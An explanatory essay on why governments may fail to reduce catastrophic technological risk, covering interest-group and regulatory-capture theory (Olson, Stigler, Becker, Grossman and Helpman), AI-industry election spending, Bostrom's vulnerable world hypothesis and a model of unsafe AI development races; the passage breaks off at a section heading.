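# Can governments reduce catastrophic technological risk? How special interests shape policies that create it

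## Why governments might accept risks they could avoid

Catastrophic technological risk is the chance that a technology, by accident or by use, kills a large share of a population or does lasting damage to civilisation. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the usual examples. Governments can reduce such risks, and some economists and political theorists ask why governments often fail to do so, or act in ways that increase them.

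The 2026 US elections offer a small example. Two networks of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates) spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state legislator who had written a bill to regulate AI, lost his primary for a seat in Congress that June. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traced one network's money to the president of the AI developer OpenAI and to the company's investors. Donors to the rival network, which says it supports tighter rules, included the chief executive of Anthropic, another AI developer.

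One argument about such cases is that the few who profit from a dangerous activity have good reason to organise, while the many who bear the risk have little reason to and mostly do not. Officials then hear from only one side and make policy that favours it. Luke Kemp, a scholar at Cambridge, gave a strong version of this argument in a *Guardian* interview, which the Burlington Gazette reposted as *History is best told as a story of organized crime*. He said that a very small number of secretive, wealthy and powerful groups, including the arms industry and big technology firms, produce the world's catastrophic risks. The Bores race fits the argument only in part, because organised groups spent money on both sides and voters decided the outcome.

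### The basic concepts

Suppose a laboratory studying a dangerous virus can save $1 million a year by leaving out an air-filtration system, but doing so raises the yearly chance of an escape by one in 10,000. An escape would cause $100 billion of damage to the ten million people who live nearby. Leaving out the system therefore adds $10 million a year in expected damage, or $1 per resident.

Economists call that $10 million an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision. It doesn't appear in the laboratory's accounts. The lower risk from the filters would be a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it, so a resident who campaigned for the filters would be no safer than a neighbour who didn't.

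The residents probably will not campaign, because an evening at a public hearing is worth more to each of them than the $1 they stand to gain. Each leaves the effort to others, so the group does too little, which is known as a collective-action problem. The laboratory, however, has $1 million at stake and can hire a lawyer. Political scientists call this pattern concentrated benefits and diffuse costs, and the economist Mancur Olson built a theory of pressure groups on it. A special interest is a group that gains from a policy in a way the general public does not. It can be a private firm or a ministry that runs the laboratory itself.

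The laboratory's director lives nearby too, so she shares the danger. Catastrophic risk differs in this way from a tariff or a subsidy, where the winners need not share in the losses. But her share of the danger is $1, the same as everyone else's, and will matter little to her compared with the saving.

Now suppose a state inspector waives the filtration rule, leaving the public $9 million a year worse off than if he had enforced it. The waiver is a government failure, which occurs when government action, or a refusal to act, leaves people worse off than an available alternative would. It may also be regulatory capture, in which a regulator is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of those it regulates. But the inspector could have misjudged the odds without any influence from the laboratory.

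Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding test for identifying regulatory capture. Anyone who alleges it should offer an account of the public interest that critics could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. An industry's gain from a rule doesn't prove capture by itself, because coincidence or a regulator's mistake could produce the same result.

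Capture also comes in degrees. In the same book's conclusion, *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture weak if a regulation's benefits still exceed its costs plus the loss that capture causes, and strong if they fall short. For example, a filtration rule with benefits of $10 million and costs of $1 million is weakly captured if exemptions won by the industry lose another $4 million. The rule still does $5 million of good, so repealing it would be a mistake. Moss and Carpenter think that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured and that strong capture is rare. The form of capture that matters most for safety rules is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms press to weaken regulation. They add that firms today do this more often than they press to turn regulation against their competitors.

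### Leigh's account of underinvestment

Special interests are only one possible reason governments neglect these risks. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist and assistant minister, gives several others.

Leigh begins with a gap. If M is the effort a society puts into reducing the risk, the marginal social benefit of that effort exceeds the marginal private benefit, or MSB(M) > MPB(M), so whoever decides how much to do will do too little. He treats the probability of extinction, π, as a function of two stocks: dangerous capability, A, which raises it, and defensive capacity, D, which lowers it. Effort can work through either:

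dπ/dM = (∂π/∂A)(∂A/∂M) + (∂π/∂D)(∂D/∂M)

The first product is the risk avoided by holding back dangerous capability, and the second is the risk avoided by building defences.

Leigh's most basic explanation for the gap is that most of the people with a stake in survival do not exist yet. Future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so their interests count only as much as living people choose. Countries also free-ride on each other. A state that pays for safer laboratories lowers the risk for every other state, so each has reason to hope that another will pay.

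Rewards are also uneven. Whoever builds a more capable system gains profit or strategic advantage, while much of the value of a safeguard goes to rivals and later generations, so A tends to grow faster than D. Uncertainty makes this worse. Insurers can price house fires because they know from past records that about one house in 300 has one each year, but nobody has a comparable record for extinction, and the estimate that officials use may be well below the true figure. Finally, a minister who prevents a disaster by tightening access to dangerous pathogen sequences may have no visible result to point to, and an individual voter gains almost nothing by learning enough to notice the success.

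Hardly any of this depends on lobbying. Leigh does not discuss interest groups or regulatory capture. He comes closest in observing that the costs of mitigation are "immediate and concentrated" while its benefits are delayed and diffuse. The special-interest argument starts from that pattern, but he does not ask who would organise to avoid those costs. Gabriel Recchia and Haydn Belfield, two risk researchers at Cambridge, explain government neglect in a similar way, citing short political terms, the lack of a sharp past lesson and the temptation to let other countries pay. They too leave out lobbying. In a review on the Independent Institute's website, Christopher Coyne, an economist at George Mason University, had criticised Leigh's earlier book on catastrophe for the same omission.

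On Leigh's account, a country with no lobbyists would still spend too little on survival. Low spending therefore cannot count as evidence of special-interest pressure.

### Three claims that need separating

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that governments spend too little on prevention (the underspending claim), that they favour organised groups when they set risk policy (the favouritism claim), and, most boldly, that they create more catastrophic risk than they remove (the net-harm claim).

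In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Tabarrok (2024) argues that government control of AI would probably make its worst dangers worse, because governments have strong incentives to be short-sighted, to compete violently with each other and to hand favours to small, well-organised groups. He draws on public choice, which studies politics by treating voters, politicians and officials as people pursuing their own aims.

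Tabarrok's examples support the claims unevenly. For favouritism, he cites a US Senate hearing on AI at which members worried about royalties for musicians and local news media, and an environmental law with exemptions for oil and gas but none for solar or wind farms. The hearing shows organised groups getting attention, but Tabarrok grants that protecting copyright holders is less dangerous than losing control of AI weapons. For net harm, he cites nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian use and raced each other to build bombs. Coyne similarly argues that states are solely responsible for the threat of nuclear war, and that governments produce "public bads" as well as public goods. But the motive in this case is military competition, and neither writer shows that an arms manufacturer or any other special interest drove the decision to build the bombs.

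The net-harm claim also needs a comparison with what would happen otherwise, and the replies to Tabarrok on the forum LessWrong went straight to this point. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, accepted that regulation often misfires but thought a world without any regulation of advanced AI was in more danger still. Another commenter asked why anyone would prefer to trust firms, which care about the next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that firms handle time better than politicians do: a retiring farmer will not exhaust his soil, because that would lower the price of the farm. The answer works for damage that a buyer would pay to avoid. It does not work for an externality, since a danger that falls on strangers takes nothing off the price. Richard Ngo, on the other side, thought governments might well prove worse than companies at alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue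 the aims people intend. (Tabarrok had earlier argued, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), that a global surveillance state of the kind the philosopher Nick Bostrom has discussed might raise the risk.)

Either claim can hold without the other. A safety agency may favour industry and still prevent more harm than it causes, which is called weak capture. Such a case supports the favouritism claim but counts against the net-harm claim. The reverse is true when a state builds a doomsday weapon out of fear, without any contractor urging it to.

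### Three rival explanations

Even where a government plainly accepts a risk it could avoid, special-interest pressure has three competitors.

Governments may accept avoidable risks because voters are short-sighted. If so, politicians are giving people what they want, and policy should be lax where the public is indifferent and become stricter once the public is alarmed. If special interests are the cause, policy should diverge from public opinion. A safety measure that most voters know about and want, but that the affected industry opposes and the government does not adopt, would be evidence of their influence.

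Rivalry between states may push governments to accept avoidable risks. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes policymakers around the world who believe they must dismantle AI safeguards to keep other powers from dominating the technology. Abiri thinks this belief is mistaken, but people can act on a mistaken belief without being paid to. If rivalry is the cause, we should expect governments to relax mainly the rules that would put them at a disadvantage against a competitor, and to accept limits once the competitor does too. If special interests are the cause, we should expect lax rules even for activities with no strategic value, and even after a treaty. The two causes are hard to separate in public debate because firms that want fewer rules also have good reason to talk about foreign rivals. Private records and the order in which people took up the argument are better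 evidence than speeches.

Officials may also be honestly wrong about the size of the risk. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that people neglect very rare catastrophes because they can recall no past instance and because they become numb when the number of victims is very large. He also observes that experts tend to worry more than the public about such risks, the reverse of the usual pattern. If officials' mistakes are honest, they should overrate some risks and underrate others, and correct their estimates when better evidence arrives. Mistakes that always favour the same industry, and that persist despite warnings from the regulator's own scientists, look more like the result of pressure.

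That last test has a weakness, because an industry's influence can be the reason an official is honestly mistaken. Moss and Carpenter use the legal scholar James Kwak's term "cultural capture" for cases in which regulators absorb an industry's view of the world so thoroughly that they sincerely believe helping the industry serves the public.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal models can show under what conditions a few organised people could defeat a large majority, but not that this happened in a given case.

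White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races called by the morning after the November 2026 vote. The side backed by the crypto and AI industries' super PACs lost nine of them. This is evidence against the idea that spending alone wins elections. It is weaker evidence about whether money influences policy, because most of the races the industries spent in were safe seats, and a donor who backs a certain winner may be seeking goodwill more than victory.

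Statistical studies can show that policy and industry wishes are correlated across many decisions. But in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the book he edited with Moss, Carpenter warns that few such studies rule out other explanations, such as the industry and the public wanting the same thing. The book includes such a case. Scholars had long attributed the US Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to widen the broadcast band to the influence of established stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found no evidence of improper pressure. They also found that every major group, including listeners, had supported the decision. Researchers also disagree about how much bias amounts to capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that there is no accepted unit for measuring it, and that one weakened rule or one missed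 inspection may or may not qualify.

Case histories come closest to showing intent because they can draw on letters, minutes and testimony, but even a frank letter can mislead. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, because the older it grew, the more it would take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted him ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss point out that Olney was only predicting what the commission would do, and that his letter is no evidence of what it did. Histories of disaster are also biased, because researchers seldom write about disasters that precautions prevented, such as a leak stopped by a laboratory's filters. Cases in which a government did cut a risk over organised opposition help to correct this bias and show that such opposition does not always prevail.

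## Models of how organised groups win

Suppose ten firms want permission for a new technology that would earn them $2 billion, or $200 million each. The technology adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. Its expected cost to the public is therefore $10 billion, about $30 for each of 330 million people, and the country would be $8 billion better off without it. Economists have built several models of such contests between firms and the public, and the firms do not win in all of them.

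### Why the firms lobby and the public does not

Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, turned the collective-action problem into a rule. If people pursue their own gain, a member of a group will pay for the whole effort alone only if

F > C/V

where V is the group's total gain, C is the cost of securing it, and F is the fraction of the gain that goes to that member.

If a $50 million campaign would win approval, C/V is 1/40. Each firm's share of the gain is 1/10, so any one of the ten would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. If $50 million would also be enough for the public to block the project, the public's C/V is 1/200, so the campaign would save two hundred times what it cost. But each citizen's share of that saving is one in 330 million, or $30, so no citizen would pay for the campaign alone.

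Small donations do not solve the problem. A citizen who gives $10 supplies one five-millionth of the campaign's funding. If her gift raises the chance of success in proportion, then even if she would pay $10,000 to escape a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying in the disaster, her $10 buys only a fifth of a cent's worth of safety.

The firms free-ride too. A firm that gets a tenth of the profit has no reason to keep paying once another dollar of lobbying brings the industry less than $10, so Olson expected small groups to spend less than would be best for them as a group. A citizen, though, has no reason to keep paying once another dollar brings the public less than $330 million. Ten firms can also watch one another and negotiate how to split the cost. If 400 workshops shared the same $2 billion, each would gain $5 million and none would pay for the campaign alone. This theory implies that governments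 will treat a dangerous technology more leniently when a few firms control it than when many do.

Some large groups do organise. Olson (2008), in the dictionary entry *collective action*, attributed their success to "selective incentives", rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Trade unions often make membership a condition of employment, and some farm organisations deduct dues from the rebates that farm cooperatives pay. People who share only a small chance of dying in a disaster have no such incentives. At the end of his 1965 book, Olson listed groups that "suffer in silence", including the multitudes with an interest in peace, who have no lobby to match the lobbies that occasionally have an interest in war.

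Olson admitted that his theory is not much use for charities, religious bodies or people devoted to a cause, which is a serious gap because many campaigners against nuclear weapons or unsafe AI belong to the last group. He allowed in a footnote that someone who expects an infinite benefit, as utopians do, could rationally make sacrifices for even a tiny share of it. A person who thinks extinction would forfeit an immense future might reason the same way. He also noted that voting takes so little effort that millions vote for a party they would never give money to. The public could still vote to stop the project if enough voters knew about it.

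### Regulation as something bought

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler explained why voters usually don't stop politicians from granting favours to industries. Voters choose a representative every few years and cannot vote on each issue separately, so learning about any one issue is rarely worth the effort. If a politician refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging, and the scattered voters who disliked one favour or another won't provide enough support to keep that politician in office. Parties need "votes and resources", and an industry can supply both.

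Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. He also predicted that industries would rather have barriers against new competitors than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. Oil refiners accepted import quotas that cost American consumers $5 billion a year, although half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the refiners. Likewise, the ten firms should want approval together with a rule that keeps out an eleventh.

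Stigler's best evidence came from limits on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. States set looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railway hauls were long enough that trucks competed less, and where the roads were better. Good roads matter to the public as well as to private interests, so the public interest seems to have counted too. Together, the three factors accounted for about half the variation between states for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a 14,000-pound load on trucks serving one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that linked two or more and so competed with the railway. Stigler also studied when states began licensing eleven occupations, from barbers to vets, but over half his estimates were too weak to tell from chance, and he called the results "not robust".

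Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, built a more general model in 1976. In it, a politician wants support from both producers and consumers, and raises an industry's profits only until the support gained from producers equals the support lost among consumers. The industry therefore gets less than it wants. For the ten firms, the model suggests a compromise. If a $100 million containment system would halve the danger, it would cost each firm $10 million and save each citizen $15 in expected harm, and an official worried about losing votes would require it.

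But this kind of compromise depends on the losers noticing their losses. Citizens see a $15 rise in an electricity bill, but they receive no notice of a $15 rise in expected harm, and in almost every year the actual harm is zero. If citizens do not respond at all, Peltzman's politician gives the firms everything they ask for.

### Whether waste provokes resistance

Gary Becker was more hopeful about the losing side. *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983) models politics as a contest in which winners and losers both apply pressure, and the outcome depends on how efficiently each side does so. Deadweight cost, the part of the losers' loss that nobody gains, is central to the model. The higher it is, the less the winners get for their effort and the harder the losers resist.

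A $2 billion subsidy might cost taxpayers $2.4 billion, or about $7 per person. The project gives the same firms $2 billion but costs $30 per person, so on Becker's account it should meet far more opposition. If the public instead paid the firms $3 billion to drop the project, the firms would gain an extra $1 billion and the public would save $7 billion.

Governments often choose the wasteful method anyway. One reason is Stigler's point about newcomers, since paying firms to abandon dangerous projects would encourage other firms to propose some. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) gave another reason in *Inefficient Redistribution*. Farmers may prefer price supports to cash because price supports keep people in farming, and the number of farmers determines their later political power.

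Stigler's data on occupational licensing give some support to Becker's view that affected parties fight back when they can organise. Vets were the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers, who lived locally and knew what a vet cost. States with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later.

Catastrophes often harm people who have no political voice in the country that creates the risk, or who don't know about it. Suppose that, of the $10 billion expected loss, $6 billion falls on people not yet born, $2 billion on foreigners and $2 billion on living residents, of whom one in ten has heard of the project. Only $200 million of the loss then falls on people at home who could knowingly object. Doubling the harm to people not yet born would make the project much more wasteful without increasing opposition from its victims, so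 others would have to object on their behalf.

Foreigners have more influence, because their governments can threaten trade measures or offer a treaty. Unaware residents can learn from a leak, an accident or a good newspaper story, so Becker's prediction may come true late. Firms have reason to delay this. Stigler counted among the costs of winning legislation the "expensive programs to educate (or uneducate)" an industry's own members and other interested industries, and a firm can aim such a programme at the public too. Becker's prediction is therefore reasonable for waste that informed residents bear now, but weak for most of the losses that make a risk catastrophic.

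### What it would take to buy approval

None of these models puts a price on a decision. Grossman and Helpman (1992), in *Protection For Sale*, a paper on tariffs that a journal published in 1994, supplied one. Lobbies tell the government how much they will contribute under each possible policy, and the government chooses the policy that maximises

G = C + aW

where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of the whole population, and a is the weight officials give to a dollar of welfare compared with a dollar of contributions.

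Approving the project changes W by 2 − 10 = −8 billion dollars. Officials lose 8a billion by approving it, so the firms must contribute at least that much. The firms will pay no more than the $2 billion they stand to gain, so the project passes only if 8a is less than 2, or a is below 0.25. At a = 0.1, the firms could buy approval for $0.8 billion and keep $1.2 billion.

The result can change if even a small share of the public organises. A lobby representing a fraction s of the population would offer up to 10s to stop the project, which then passes only if 2 − 10s − 8a is above zero. At a = 0.1, a lobby representing 12% of the population, about 40 million people, could block it. No such lobby exists, for the reasons Olson gave.

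The size of a therefore matters a great deal, and economists have estimated it from US trade barriers. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, found that the pattern of protection in 1983 fitted the model's basic predictions, but that officials gave welfare 50 to 88 times the weight of contributions. Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000) put the figure in the thousands. The table shows what such numbers imply for a project worth $2 billion to its backers when nobody lobbies against it.

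| Weight on welfare (a) | Largest expected loss at which the project still passes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | $22 billion |
| 0.25 | $10 billion |
| 1 | $4 billion |
| 50 | $2.04 billion |
| 88 | $2.02 billion |

At the estimated weights, contributions could change the decision only for projects whose expected harm barely exceeds their profit. A project that does five times as much harm as good would still be rejected.

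The estimates may be unreliable. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a simpler world in which the government protects organised industries when imports surge. The standard method, applied to the simulated data, still produced results that seemed to confirm Grossman and Helpman's model, so it may be a weak test of that model. Tariffs are also a poor guide to policy on catastrophic risk, because their costs appear in shop prices, which officials can look up. But the estimates are consistent with the economist Gordon Tullock's observation that the losses from competition for political favours look small compared with the value of the favours. Either officials seldom sell favours, or firms have a cheaper way of getting them.

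### What officials believe

One cheaper way to get the project approved is to change what officials count in W. The calculation so far assumes that they know the expected loss and count all of it. Suppose they count only a fraction b. They then think that approving the project changes welfare by 2 − 10b, which is positive when b is below 0.2. Below that level, the project passes without lobbying, whatever the value of a, because even officials who care only about the public think the public gains.

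With a at 50, a full campaign of contributions raises the critical value of b only from 0.2 to 0.204. A firm facing such officials would waste its money on contributions and would do better to persuade them that the chance of disaster is below 1 in 5,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, or that the damage would stay under $2 trillion. It could fund research, lend its engineers to the ministry or hire the ministry's former staff. Influence over what officials believe may therefore matter more than money given to politicians, though money can pay for that influence too. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a framework for comparing AI bills, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) similarly say that capture need not involve corruption and often works through gaps in expertise, the movement of staff between industry and government, and control of the agenda.

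Officials can also arrive at a low b without influence from any organised group. If the danger is spread evenly over fifty years, a minister who looks no further than a four-year term counts 8% of it. An official who misjudges the odds may count less. Rivalry between states instead adds to the benefit officials see. A minister who thinks the technology is worth another $9 billion in strategic advantage will approve it even while counting the loss in full. Short terms, misjudged odds and rivalry between states therefore lead to the same approval as group influence, and the decision alone cannot show which one caused it.

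### Allies, entrepreneurs and agencies

The contest so far has had organised winners and unorganised losers, an arrangement the political scientist James Q. Wilson called client politics. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he described it alongside three others. If the ten firms gained at the expense of another organised industry, such as insurers who would have to pay for the disaster, the result would be interest-group politics, and either side might win. The fight between rival AI donors over Alex Bores's seat is an example. A vaccine stockpile that everyone pays for and benefits from falls under majoritarian politics, in which organised groups have less to fight over.

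Wilson's remaining type, entrepreneurial politics, is the important one for safety laws. A ban on the project would fall into this type because it would spread its benefits thinly over the public and concentrate its costs on ten firms. Legislatures do pass such laws, although Olson's logic suggests that they would not. Wilson credited entrepreneurs, such as senators, campaigners or journalists who make a career or a cause out of an issue and speak for people who have not organised. They do best after a scandal or disaster has drawn the public's attention.

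Safety campaigners sometimes find allies in the industry itself. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle recalled laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because their legal competitors had to shut. Politicians could serve the bootleggers' interests and justify it with the Baptists' moral arguments. Noll and Owen, in *What Makes Reform Happen*, similarly note that parties with money at stake in regulatory hearings typically present their demands as matters of fairness and efficiency.

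Suppose campaigners propose a safety licence for the new technology, and the ten firms support it because an eleventh could not afford the paperwork. The firms' motive is little evidence for or against the licence. If its conditions halve the danger, the public avoids $5 billion in expected harm, which could easily outweigh the higher prices that come with weaker competition. Peltzman's later view, as Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes it, allows for this. Rules can improve health or safety on balance and still favour big firms, as the cost of proving a new drug safe does. Coalitions for relaxing safety rules can have the same structure, with contractors supporting people who sincerely believe the country needs the technology for its defence.

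Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, draws on the work of Olson and Stigler to oppose new laws written specially for AI. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and would rather leave most disputes to courts applying existing law. People who worry about catastrophic risk use the same theory to explain why safety rules are too weak. Both can be right, since an industry may want fewer duties for itself and more obstacles for its rivals. But we can't predict from the theory alone which aim will prevail.

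A special interest can also be part of the state. William Niskanen, an economist, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that heads of agencies seek larger budgets and know much more about their costs than the legislators who fund them. Suppose a weapons laboratory would produce work worth $1.6 billion with its first $1 billion of funding, but only $0.5 billion more with a second $1 billion. Legislators would do best to fund only the first billion. But if the laboratory offers them only the full $2 billion programme, they will still accept, because the work is worth $2.1 billion in total. The laboratory needs no campaign contributions, and its own scientists may be the ones telling the legislature how dangerous the work is.

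Niskanen probably treated officials as too alike. Directors cannot keep the budget for themselves, and some prefer a small agency that stays out of trouble to a large one that does not. His point about the imbalance of information is more durable for the argument about risk, because that imbalance would give an agency influence over b even if its director did not want to expand.

### Why rare disasters mobilise so few

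Wilson's entrepreneurs need public attention, and Jonathan Wiener's "tragedy of the uncommons" explains why rare catastrophes seldom attract it. In the tragedy of the commons, many users gradually ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery. They can see the catch falling and may learn to cooperate before the fish are gone. People cannot learn this way from a catastrophe that has never happened, which Wiener regards as the best reason for taking precautions in advance. He adds that the usual deterrents fail, because a big enough disaster may leave no court to award damages and no defendant able to pay them.

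The worked example shows that experience can be misleading. If a government approves a hundred projects like this one, there is about a 90% chance that none will end in disaster. Each year without a disaster makes the people who gave warnings look foolish, even though their estimate was correct. Even a thousand projects would not settle whether the risk per project is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, because the chance of no disaster would be 37% at the higher risk and 82% at the lower. Officials therefore have to rely on someone's theory of the danger, and the firms may employ most of the people qualified to offer one.

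Public indifference also makes lobbying cheaper, since an industry has less to overcome when people are not worried to begin with.

### What the models leave open

Most of these models take as given which groups are organised. Grossman and Helpman suggested modelling how lobbies form as a possible extension, and Stigler admitted that economics had no satisfactory theory of how groups behave. The models also include little about elections. Sean Gailmard and John Patty have since modelled voters who reason well but still get too little prevention. In models of arms races, fear of a rival leads to a similar result.

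The more damaging charge is that the theory can explain anything. Stigler's favourite examples included the US airline regulator, which had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938, and the licensing of interstate lorries. Within a decade Congress had begun to dismantle both systems, over the objections of firms that profited from them. A reader of Stigler would not have expected this, or the strict environmental, health and safety laws that Congress passed in the 1970s, which imposed concentrated costs on powerful industries.

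*The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation* (Peltzman, 1989) defended the theory in light of deregulation. On Becker's reasoning, regulation may have grown so wasteful that the firms had little left to protect while their customers had more and more to gain from ending it. That may be true, but unless someone measures the waste beforehand, the theory can attribute any rule's survival to low waste and its repeal to high waste, so no outcome could count against it. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) had already judged that the evidence for capture did not decisively refute the older view that regulation serves the public.

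The remedy is to set the numbers before looking at the result. If a is 50 and the officials' own papers estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of $10 trillion in damage, Grossman and Helpman's model predicts that they will reject the ten firms' project. If they approve it anyway, campaign contributions are not the explanation.

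## Would a stronger government or a world government lower the risk?

Models of lobbying usually describe one government and its citizens. But viruses and missiles cross borders, and a country that gives up a dangerous technology may only fall behind countries that keep it. Some writers conclude that governments need far more power to monitor their citizens, and that the world needs an authority that can make governments cooperate. Others reply that such an authority would itself be dangerous.

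### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

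A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be eight thousand such people in a world of eight billion.

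He hypothesises that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things almost everyone condemns. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary widely, so that many act from self-interest and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

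Weapons that anyone can make are only one way for a civilisation to be vulnerable. Powerful states might have strong reasons to use a weapon, for example if striking first in a nuclear war would let them escape retaliation. Millions of people might each do slight damage for a small gain, as they do by emitting greenhouse gases, and the total could be catastrophic if the climate were several times more sensitive. An invention might also carry a danger that its makers had missed. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the 6 that American scientists expected, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

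Bostrom considers four remedies. He thinks halting all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Changing people's motives would achieve little where a single attacker could cause a catastrophe. He guesses halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5% or 10%. The other two remedies are policing that could intercept almost anyone preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance that could compel states. Some dangers would need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to police its citizens closely, and some states would refuse unless others forced them.

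To show what such policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI programs screen the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. He argues that governments could not safely wait for a black ball before building such a system, because construction would take years and they might have only hours or days of warning.

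Bostrom does not recommend the tag. He calls the truth of his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His argument gives one reason for more surveillance and global governance, but he does not judge whether the reasons against them are stronger. He mentions that despots would become harder to overthrow, and that a world government could be captured by "a sufficiently pernicious ideology or special interest group" and might then never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way. He would begin with narrower measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and closer tracking of biological materials.

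### What rivalry does to safety

Bostrom's case for global governance rests on the claim that rivals will take risks that none of them wants. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race, so a team can make up for lower capability by cutting safety. The winner's project then succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

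If two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both choose full safety, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is, each has a 50% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. But if one team cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach s = 0.5, where a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.595 × 0.4 = 0.238. The race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would be if both had stayed at full safety.

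In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own project dangerous.

Knowledge changes the calculation. Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake, which works out as its lead divided by e. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes very few precautions. The formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derived give these chances of disaster:

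| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and so does a higher µ, which means that skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. But when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because a larger field is more likely to include a strong team that can win without taking risks.

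Ignorance is always safest in this model, which is a problem for proposals to have inspectors report how far each side has got. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a later analysis, finds, however, that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when a small lead is likely to decide the race. Otherwise, rivals may learn that they are far apart and compete less. People playing a simplified AI race also behaved roughly as the theory suggests. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option.

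The race model includes no lobbying, so it shows that rivalry alone can produce a disaster that both teams would make sacrifices to avoid. This supports Bostrom's view that restraint needs enforcement. It doesn't show that the enforcer must be a world state, because any rule that bound both teams would work. The model also doesn't cover whether the enforcer would want the teams to be safe.

### Power without the motive to use it

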